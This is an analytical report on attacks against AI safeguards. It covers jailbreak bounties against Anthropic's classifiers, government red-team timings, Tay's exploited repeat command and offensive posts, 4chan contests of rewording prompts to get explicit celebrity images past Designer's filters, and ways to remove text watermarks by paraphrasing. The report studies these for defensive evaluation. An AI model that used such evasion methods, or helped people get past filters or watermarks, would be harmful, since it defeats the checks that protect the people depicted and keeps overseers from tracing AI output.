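| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The savings in the table are large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final design was attacked for only 1,736 hours, which produced a single serious jailbreak that took its finder 30 hours. The 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks at the original design's rate and about two at the exchange classifier's rate, so finding one is little evidence of further improvement. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

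The zeros in the last column depend on who was attacking. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts who weren't part of the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper doesn't mention a similar success against the fourth.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may also receive worse answers. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions without any evasion. When the researchers applied two of the successful evasion methods to the same questions, it scored 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The researchers find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

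### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also attacks their safeguards and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. On biological misuse, the experts broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with an already public method, but needed more than seven hours to break the second's and had to invent a new method. The institute attributes such progress to additional layers of protection, including monitors like Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and repair jailbreaks quickly.

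The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It reported in its 2025 review that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards alone uncovered dozens of weaknesses.

Seven hours is an estimate of the attacker's cost (C in the first section's formula) for people who break safeguards professionally. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. Its experts worked in partnership with the companies, so the figure leaves out the risk of losing an account or attracting police attention. Needing a day of expert work is a serious deterrent to someone who is merely curious, but a government weapons programme could easily supply it.

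The bounty figures count attackers' hours differently. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent a combined 3,700 hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak, though the winning team spent only a fraction of that. The average of 27 hours for the original design covers only people who succeeded. Someone who doesn't know whether they have the necessary talent should expect to spend longer, and may never succeed.

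The time it takes to break a model's safeguards on one topic is a poor guide to the time it takes on others. The institute found that the same model could be much easier to break on requests unrelated to biology, and that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, gave times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Companies often build a monitor for a single kind of misuse, and it does nothing about the rest. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against than some other subjects, because fewer innocent requests resemble the dangerous ones.

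Safeguards differ just as much between developers. Some recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. More capable models were not reliably better protected. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that the decisive factor is how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. Models whose internal parameters are public are the hardest to protect, since users can undo the training that makes them refuse requests and switch off any monitors. Davies estimated that they were 15 times easier to break than closed models.

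The times can also fall without any change to the safeguard. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The seven-hour figure predates that announcement. By late October 2026 the institute had announced no newer comparison of this kind on its blog, though companies had released several generations of models in the meantime.

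### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and offers the same underlying model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that independent experts estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

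Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely. But if the model can replace scarce expertise in useful research, it may do the same for someone designing a weapon, which makes a jailbreak more valuable. Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's earlier filters had covered a narrow range of requests related to weapons, and for Fable 5 it added one that blocked almost all biology. In Claude's apps, a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that trigger this filter. A false alarm therefore harms users less, which made it easier for Anthropic to release the model with such a broad filter.

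Two months later Anthropic narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules to permit many more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons.

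Anthropic originally left a wide "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocked as a precaution. The margin also meant that attackers gained little by disguising a dangerous question as ordinary biology, because the classifier was blocking ordinary biology too. With a smaller margin, the classifier has to distinguish real health questions from imitations, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like routine research. The company checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use requests, but its post doesn't report an attack success rate or hours of red-teaming for it. The bounty results for earlier classifiers don't show how well the new one resists attack, because those classifiers drew the line between allowed and blocked requests elsewhere.

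Outsiders have also tested Fable 5's separate cybersecurity filters. SC Media reported that a private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, and that a company called 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware without success. Another company, Trajectory Labs, got help exploiting a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days' work, though against an earlier version of the filters. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for the version Anthropic released. Given how much its own measurements vary by topic, none of this shows how well the biology filter would hold.

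The number of hours also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity that scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner finds it. The draft doesn't cover biology, where it is harder to establish what an attacker could have learned elsewhere.

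Anthropic backs up its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run afterwards to find jailbreaks that got through. It also gathers intelligence on likely attackers and keeps measures ready for a rapid response. Some approved users are exempt from the filters, so an attacker could try to gain approval or take over an approved account. The most direct way around the classifiers is to steal the model. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. It judges that such states are not currently prioritizing this.

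## Two Microsoft products whose filters met organised groups

Anthropic had to pay people to attack its classifiers, but people attacked two Microsoft products for fun. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and their makers appear to have used Designer, Microsoft's free image generator. Both products had filters, and in both cases people who got past them told others how.

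### Tay and its Chinese predecessor

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team built Tay to talk like a 19-year-old American and to learn from its conversations. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, as saying that the team had added "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay had scripted answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

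Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it released in China in 2014. In *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, Lui (2016) puts its audience at more than 40 million people. Lee explained in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that this success led the company to try a chatbot in a very different culture.

XiaoIce had forty million users, but many of them came to it for comfort. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a newspaper account of young people who turned to it after a broken heart or a lost job, and often told it they loved it. Such users had no reason to find out what would make a chatbot abusive. Their millions of friendly conversations were good evidence that people would enjoy talking to Tay, but weak evidence of how Tay would respond when somebody tried to make it misbehave.

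XiaoIce's filter was less reliable than it looked. Microsoft confirmed in November 2016 that it filtered "a range of topics", after reporters asked XiaoIce about subjects the Chinese state considers sensitive and received evasive answers. But Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, reported that the internet company Tencent removed the chatbot from its messaging app after screenshots showed it answering that its "China dream is to go to America". By then XiaoIce had been in use for about three years.

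### How the attack on Tay spread

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan within hours of the bot's release and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Threads from the board suggest that users baited Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours, with modest results. Then one of them came across a command that made Tay repeat whatever the user typed. Another user explained it on the board five minutes later, and from then on anyone could make Tay post any sentence.

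Tay sent some of its offensive messages without any such trick. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) recounts that a journalist at the magazine mildly teased Tay about its taste in music and got a grossly offensive reply. Reason (2016) reported that Tay also drew on users' racist remarks when it answered other people. Outsiders never established how much Tay had learned from the abuse and how much it merely repeated.

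Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Reason doubted this, arguing that people need no coordination to post silly things at a chatbot. The two accounts are easy to reconcile. Others could easily copy what one person discovered, so a public message board could have the same effect as an organised group. Lee's apology called the failure a "critical oversight for this specific attack" and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

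### The filters around Designer

Designer generates pictures from written descriptions using OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the safeguards around the same model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. A classifier checked the user's request, and blocklists caught particular words and names. ChatGPT then rewrote the request, removing the names of public figures, and another classifier checked the picture before the user saw it.

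OpenAI tested these layers in two ways. It had a language model write 500 requests for pictures of public figures, and none of the resulting images showed one. It then tested 500 requests from early users that had seemed especially likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7 percent did. At that rate, somebody who made 100 such requests would have about an even chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent.

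OpenAI also reported that its red-teamers had got past the filters by rewording their requests, and concluded that a check on the text alone was weak and that the system needed several layers. It is harder to tell how well Microsoft's version of those layers worked. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the Associated Press that people using DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures as people using Microsoft's product (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's figures therefore can't replace a test of Designer.

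### The message-board game

The research firm Graphika traced the Swift images to a 4chan community whose members had made a game of getting past image filters. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes weeks of daily competitions to find wordings that would get tools including Designer, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and DALL·E to make sexual pictures of famous women. Members got past the filters by rewording their prompts, as OpenAI's red-teamers had.

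Members who succeeded won praise and requests to share their wording, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said the members saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". A stronger filter or a reputation for security can attract such people.

The first explicit image of Swift in the 4chan thread dates from 6 January 2024, and the pictures reached X 12 days later. On 25 January, 404 Media linked them to 4chan and a Telegram group. OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge* (2024) reports that one image stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. Graphika found that the board's members had targeted many other actresses, singers and politicians more often than Swift. The filters had therefore been failing for weeks before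 the failure became news, and anyone judging them by public complaints would have thought they were working.

The evidence that Designer produced the Swift pictures is strong but indirect. 404 Media found that the Telegram group used Designer. OpenAI said the images did not come from its own tools, while Microsoft said only that it was investigating.

### The earlier warning

On 1 December 2023, more than a month before the first Swift image, Jones had told Microsoft about a way past DALL·E 3's safeguards. Microsoft replied that day through its internal incident system, in a message GeekWire published, that the problem did not seem to affect its network or accounts. It suggested that he contact OpenAI and closed the case. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3 and complaining that its content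 filters were "not rigorously tested". He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded it.

Microsoft and OpenAI both later said that they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not bypass their filters, but he maintained that it did. His open letter was mainly about violent and disturbing images, and no public evidence establishes that the 4chan users relied on the same weakness. His warning is better evidence about how Microsoft handled reports than about this attack. Jones wrote in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board in March 2024, that the company's address for reporting AI problems led to five employees and issued no tracking numbers. A senior manager for the product had told him that reports sent there did not reach the product's team.

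After the Swift images spread, Microsoft strengthened Designer's filtering of text requests, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Some people who had been abusing the tool soon complained that it was "toast" because requests for celebrities now produced generic women, according to B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*. Complaints from attackers are a useful sign that a repair has worked, at least for now. Microsoft blocked further requests in March, Neowin reported, after Jones kept finding harmful pictures.

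### What a hostile test would have found

Miller and colleagues argue that Microsoft did not need to foresee this particular abuse to prepare for it, even though no company can foresee every abuse. Its developers knew that Tay would change as it learned, so they should have expected surprises and limited the possible damage beforehand. Miller and colleagues say staff should have monitored Tay closely during the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive messages and the attackers never learned whether they had succeeded.

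Reviewing every message before Tay posted it would have been a large but manageable job. According to the AI Incident Database's report, Tay posted about 95,000 messages in 16 hours, or nearly 6,000 an hour. If each message took ten seconds to review, 17 people working at once could have kept up. Tay would have replied more slowly, but that is a minor drawback in an experiment.

The repeat command weakens the reply further, because it had little to do with learning. Strangers with no plan and no documentation found it within six hours, so a hostile tester would almost certainly have found it too. The tester would probably also have provoked some of Tay's unprompted insults, since a journalist did so by accident. Microsoft's user studies could easily have missed both if the participants were just chatting.

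Ordinary use does reveal faults that harmless requests can trigger. Jones found that Designer sometimes added a sexualised picture of a woman when asked only for a "car accident", and OpenAI had noticed the same tendency in an early version of DALL·E 3. Enough harmless requests will expose a failure of that kind, but they are much less likely to expose one that appears only after dozens of deliberate rewordings.

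OpenAI's red-teamers had already found that rewording a prompt could get past safeguards, and had published this three months before the Swift images. The missing step was for Microsoft to test whether the weakness survived behind Designer's own filters. Its testers could have kept trying new wordings after each repair, even though they could not have listed every wording that a forum would discover in weeks of daily contests or predicted which celebrity's pictures would spread furthest. If new wordings kept working, Microsoft would have known that the filter could not withstand a persistent group.

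### Image generators since 2024

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a successor to DALL·E 3, introduced in March 2025, that could make photorealistic pictures and alter photographs that users supplied. A user who uploads a photograph of a woman can alter it without typing her name, so the filters on such a generator have to check pictures as well as words.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the newer arrangement. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about what the user intends, examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, and then the resulting image. This handles rewording better than a list of blocked terms because it can catch a forbidden picture however the user asked for it.

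OpenAI tested the system with requests designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the share of these requests that ended with the user seeing a forbidden image. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in version 2.5.

| Model | All categories | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% |

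The improvement is smaller than it looks. The percentages for sexual content would fit a set of only 193 requests, in which case they represent four, two and one images. OpenAI found none of the differences in the table statistically significant, and notes that the set of requests was fixed, whereas a forum's members adjust their wording every day. The system also relies heavily on its filters. With Sunburst, they blocked 89 percent of the sexual requests, while only 10 percent led to a harmless picture. OpenAI has since released version 2.6.

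Other companies' products have failed without an attacker. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, a generator from Elon Musk's xAI, had made sexually explicit images and videos of Taylor Swift from an innocuous request, according to *Taylor Swift deepfake pornography controversy*.

The 4chan users have changed their tools. López G. found in *Abusing Athletes* that during the 2026 Winter Olympics they made fake sexual images of several competitors with models running on their own computers. Those models have no moderation, and users shared add-on files that made them better at depicting particular women. She attributes the change partly to tighter restrictions on mainstream generators and partly to easier access to other tools.

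The tighter filters have evidently made mainstream products less convenient for this kind of abuse. But people have little reason to keep attacking a filtered model once an unfiltered one can produce the same pictures. Fewer recorded cases of abuse on the mainstream generators could therefore result from stronger filters, attackers moving elsewhere, or both.

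## Watermarks in AI-written text

A text watermark lets someone recognise a passage as machine-written. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Bergmann (2026), in the IBM article *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, noted "essentially zero controversy" about it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry a version of the same watermark. Within days, programmers had released tools that they said would remove it. Both companies use the same published method, so a weakness in it can't explain why people targeted only Anthropic's watermark.

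### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time, treated here as a whole word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then uses a random number to pick one according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would do about equally well. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words replace the random number. The same key and the same words always lead to the same choice, but the choices look random to anyone without the key.

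The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this approach in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. In his version, a program combines the key, the preceding words and each candidate word i to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives that word, the program writes the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key produces the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the program writes "grey". The key produces different numbers after different preceding words, and over many sentences the program still chooses "overcast" 60 percent of the time, as it would without a watermark. The exponent ensures this because an unlikely word needs a number very close to 1 to be chosen.

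The chosen words therefore tend to have high numbers. Anyone with the key can recompute the number for each word in a passage and add up the score

S = Σ −ln(1 − rₜ)

where rₜ is the number belonging to word t. In unmarked text, the numbers have nothing to do with the words, and each term averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the average depends on how much choice the model had. A word that the model was certain to write still averages 1, while a choice between two equally likely words averages 1.5.

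An unmarked text of 400 words scores 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose a marked text of the same length has 240 places where the model chose between two equally likely words and 160 where it had no choice. The chosen words score 1.5 each on average and the others score 1, so the average total is 240 × 1.5 + 160, or 520. That is six standard deviations above the unmarked average, far more than chance would produce.

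The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A 100-word passage with the same mix of choices has a surplus of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so it stands out by three standard deviations instead of six. Watermarks are even harder to detect in computer code and plain statements of fact, because these leave the model fewer choices.

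### What SynthID-Text changes

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces Aaronson's single comparison with a knockout tournament. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sets out the procedure. The program has m keys, one for each round, and uses them to give every candidate word a 0 or a 1:

g(x, c) = hash(k, c, x) mod 2

Here k is the key for the round, c is the preceding words and x is the candidate. The hash scrambles its inputs into a number, and "mod 2" takes the remainder, 0 or 1, after dividing that number by two. The program draws 2^m candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear many times. It then pairs them off. In each round a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The program writes the word that wins the last round.

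With only one round and two equally likely words, the two draws differ half the time. When they differ, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, so the chosen words average 0.625 instead of 0.5. The detector tests for this kind of excess, averaged over all the rounds and words in a passage.

In the configuration Google tested on Gemini, the tournament does not change how likely any single reply is. Google compared users' ratings of nearly twenty million live replies, with and without the watermark, and found no difference. A stronger configuration makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's choices. One remaining drawback, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification*, is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike when the key is fixed.

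### How much editing removes the mark

Each word's score depends on the word itself and the words before it. Suppose that in the 400-word example, each score depends on five consecutive words. Changing one word then spoils up to five scores. If an editor changes a share q of the words, scattered through the text, a share (1 − q)⁵ of the scores survives.

| Words changed | Surplus left | Average score | Standard deviations above unmarked text |
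|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 520 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 493 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 471 | 3.5 |
| 2 in 10 | 33% | 439 | 2.0 |
| 3 in 10 | 17% | 420 | 1.0 |

A detector would still recognise watermarked text after an editor changed 5% of the words. It could not after the editor changed 30%, because the text would then score only about one standard deviation above the average for unmarked text, and about one in six unmarked texts score at least that high.

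The position of the changes also matters. If an editor rewrites the same 120 words as one continuous block, only 124 scores are spoiled, and the rest of the text still stands out by about four standard deviations. A longer text can also remain detectable after edits that would hide the watermark in a shorter one. If a document is ten times as long and someone changes three words in ten throughout, it still stands out by about three standard deviations. Whether an edit removes a watermark therefore depends on the length of the text and the detector's threshold. Nemecek and colleagues observe that neither side in the public argument about Claude specified these.

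Changing three words in ten by hand is tedious. Asking another language model to paraphrase the text takes seconds.

### The European rule and Claude's watermark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that machines can detect it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

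The European Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which describes ways to meet the binding requirements of Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories also promised to provide ways to detect their marks.

In 2024, OpenAI explained why it would not release a text watermark it had already built. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that people could get around the mark, that even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag a great deal of text, and that the burden would fall unevenly on people who write in a second language. In October 2026, the company changed course and said it would watermark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

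Anthropic first disclosed Claude's watermark on its support pages and explained it in a longer post on 14 August. Every Claude model released after 2 August would have it worldwide, and users could not turn it off. Anthropic acknowledged that detection works poorly on short passages and on text that leaves little choice of wording. It also said that a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved, since Claude may have heavily edited a person's text rather than written it. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a complete rewrite will.

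Anthropic added that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrites every sentence, but not if another AI does it.

Many users objected, some for reasons that had nothing to do with deception. One complaint, in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026), was that the mark covers text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. This is less worrying than it sounds, because proofreading leaves only a weak mark. If Claude copied 380 of 400 words and freely chose each of the other 20 from two equally good options, the surplus would be 10, or half a standard deviation. People whose text Claude has rewritten at length have more reason to worry that others will take it for Claude's own work.

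### What the removal tools did

The best-known tool was Watermarks Remover, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, who built the first version in about five hours. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) mentioned a project with more than 4,500 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 19 August, Meyer's tool had more than 14,000, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 percent in a week.

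The early tools mostly stripped hidden characters from text and metadata from files, which is easy to program. But Claude's text watermark is in neither place, because it consists entirely of the choice of words. Anthropic had stated that it inserted no hidden characters, and people who inspected Claude's text character by character found none.

The tools' developers had some reason to look for hidden characters. In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training. A month before the announcement, Goedecke (2026) suspected in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that both OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes used look-alike characters, such as unusual spaces, that could serve as a mark. A tool that replaces such characters removes a possible trace of AI, but not the one that had alarmed people.

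A tool has to rewrite the text to remove a watermark like Claude's. SC Media reported that Meyer admitted his tool could not yet do this. Six days later, Stanciuc described the tool as rewriting text after stripping the characters and metadata, but with no guarantee that the watermark was gone.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check for the watermark, because there was no public detector. Without a detector, someone who tries to remove a text watermark can't tell whether the attempt worked, because the text is readable either way. By contrast, someone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot can see whether it answers, and the 4chan users could see whether they had got a forbidden picture.

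Most of the text people cleaned in August may not have had a watermark. Anthropic's post on 14 August described the watermark as a feature of future models, and in mid-September Bergmann named only Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as already having it. The stars are evidence that many people wanted such a tool, or were at least curious about one, but not that it worked.

### Who can use a detector

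Anthropic has since built a detector, but the public can't use it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil-society groups, and companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic's free public checker reads only the signed notes attached to files. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test text.

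The situation had not changed when the grace period ended. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

One argument for keeping a detector private is security. Goedecke points out that anyone with a free checker could keep changing a text until the checker no longer flagged it. Nasr and colleagues used the same loop of trial and feedback against published defenses. But outsiders need that feedback to measure how much editing the watermark survives. Nemecek and colleagues therefore suggest giving accredited testers a detector that shows its score as well as its verdict. They also want companies to release matching samples of marked and unmarked text, which they think would cost little to produce.

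### What independent tests show

Without access to Claude's detector, Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They set the detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of unwatermarked text. It detected 39 percent of watermarked 200-token passages from each model. At 400 tokens, it detected 59 percent from Gemma and 56 percent from Llama.

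If the scores vary as much as in the worked example, those results at 400 tokens correspond to a surplus of about two and a half standard deviations, not six. Even light editing could make a mark that weak hard to detect. The results come from a simple averaging detector, though, and Google supplies a trained one that may do better. Anthropic may also run its watermark at a different strength.

Computer code was much harder to recognise. The detector scored 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Between 25 and 31 percent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The watermark, which many users had feared would spoil Claude's code, reduced the share of correct programs in this test from 63.8 to 60.7 percent on Llama and made no measurable difference on Gemma.

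*VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks against synonym replacement and against paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Paraphrasing did much more damage, and no scheme was reliably detectable afterwards. The detection rate for the paper's own scheme fell below 10 percent even with the older model. Other schemes keep more of their signal. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a new watermark was still detectable in 35 percent of paraphrased texts from one model and 57 percent from another.

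Some researchers are trying to build watermarks that depend on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. In *PASA* (2026), a watermark of this kind survived word replacement in 93 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for an older scheme, and held up better under paraphrasing. The watermark's inventors ran these tests themselves, using a general-purpose paraphrasing program. They did not test an attack designed for this particular watermark, the kind of attack that broke most of the published defenses against jailbreaks.

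### An audit of Claude from outside

Desyatirikov tested whether Claude's text had a watermark, using only ordinary requests. He asked the models to write out a forty-digit number within a sentence and end the sentence with one of four fruits, changing only the number's last digit between requests. That digit should have little influence on the choice of fruit in an unmarked model. In a watermarked model, the word the key favours depends on the preceding text, so changing the digit changes which fruit it favours.

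An earlier published version of the test had found no watermark in Claude's text. One possible reason is that SynthID leaves a word unmarked if it has already used the same sequence of preceding words. If the program counts the user's prompt as already used, a test that asks the model to copy text from the prompt will always miss the watermark. Desyatirikov demonstrated this on an open model but could not tell whether Claude works that way.

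In his redesigned test, the share of Fable 5.1's answers that named the favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digit. The share varied by 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 points for Sonnet 5, both of which Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. In a similar test, an unmarked open model's answers also varied, by 59 points.

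The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic added watermarks to the two older models. On identical requests, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47. Its pattern was very like Fable's, and there were no refusals. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. His results make it likely that at least some Claude models have the watermark, but they don't measure how much editing it would survive.

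### The trade-off with false alarms

A detector can also wrongly flag text that has no watermark. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that were supposed to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked text. The SynthID detector they tested exceeded that rate on Python code with every key. Its threshold is set using a sample of unmarked text and becomes unreliable when the text being checked is of a different kind. The researchers built their own detector for OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, from the company's technical report. Its average rate stayed near 1 percent, but the rate was much higher with some keys.

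A low average false-positive rate across keys is not very reassuring, because a company normally uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flagged a human-written text and the tenth flagged 10 percent of them, the average would be 1 percent, but a company that happened to pick the tenth key would wrongly flag one human-written text in ten.

Dao and colleagues propose demanding stronger evidence before flagging a text. They split the acceptable false-alarm rate, α, into a limit α′ on false alarms for the chosen key and a probability δ that the key exceeds that limit, with α′ + δ no greater than α. They then flag a text only if the chance of so high a score is below α′ × δ. If α is 1 percent, an even split sets this threshold at 0.5 percent × 0.5 percent, or one in 40,000. The method suits schemes like Aaronson's but doesn't fix detectors that depend on a sample, like SynthID's.

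In the 400-word example, this correction would raise the threshold from about 2.4 standard deviations to 4.3. The text in which an editor had changed one word in 20 scores 4.6 on average, so it would only just be detected. The correction protects innocent writers, but it also lets people escape detection with less editing.

### Is a removable watermark worth having?

Goedecke thinks text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, because the mark depends on subtle choices of vocabulary and even a fairly weak unmarked model can paraphrase them away. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The European rule requires providers to add marks, but Dellinger (2026) noted in *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* that no rule prevents a person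 from removing one.

Adding watermarks to every large provider's models also won't help much. Paraphrasing Claude's text with another company's watermarked model would replace one mark with another, and each company can normally check only for its own. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, where they can leave the watermarking step out of the program that draws each word.

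The case for the watermark is that most people who copy a chatbot's answer don't paraphrase it first. The mark remains when they paste the text elsewhere, and a long enough passage may still be recognisable after they correct a few words. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that anyone trying to remove the mark doesn't know which words carry it, so they have to change many of them and may make the text worse. A user who likes Claude's wording therefore has some reason not to paraphrase it.

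These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. The watermark is nearly useless against a propagandist who knows about it and can use another model. It could still help a researcher estimate how much of a website's text came from Claude, if few of the people posting there had a reason to hide that they used it. The estimate would be a minimum, since text without a detectable mark may also be machine-written.

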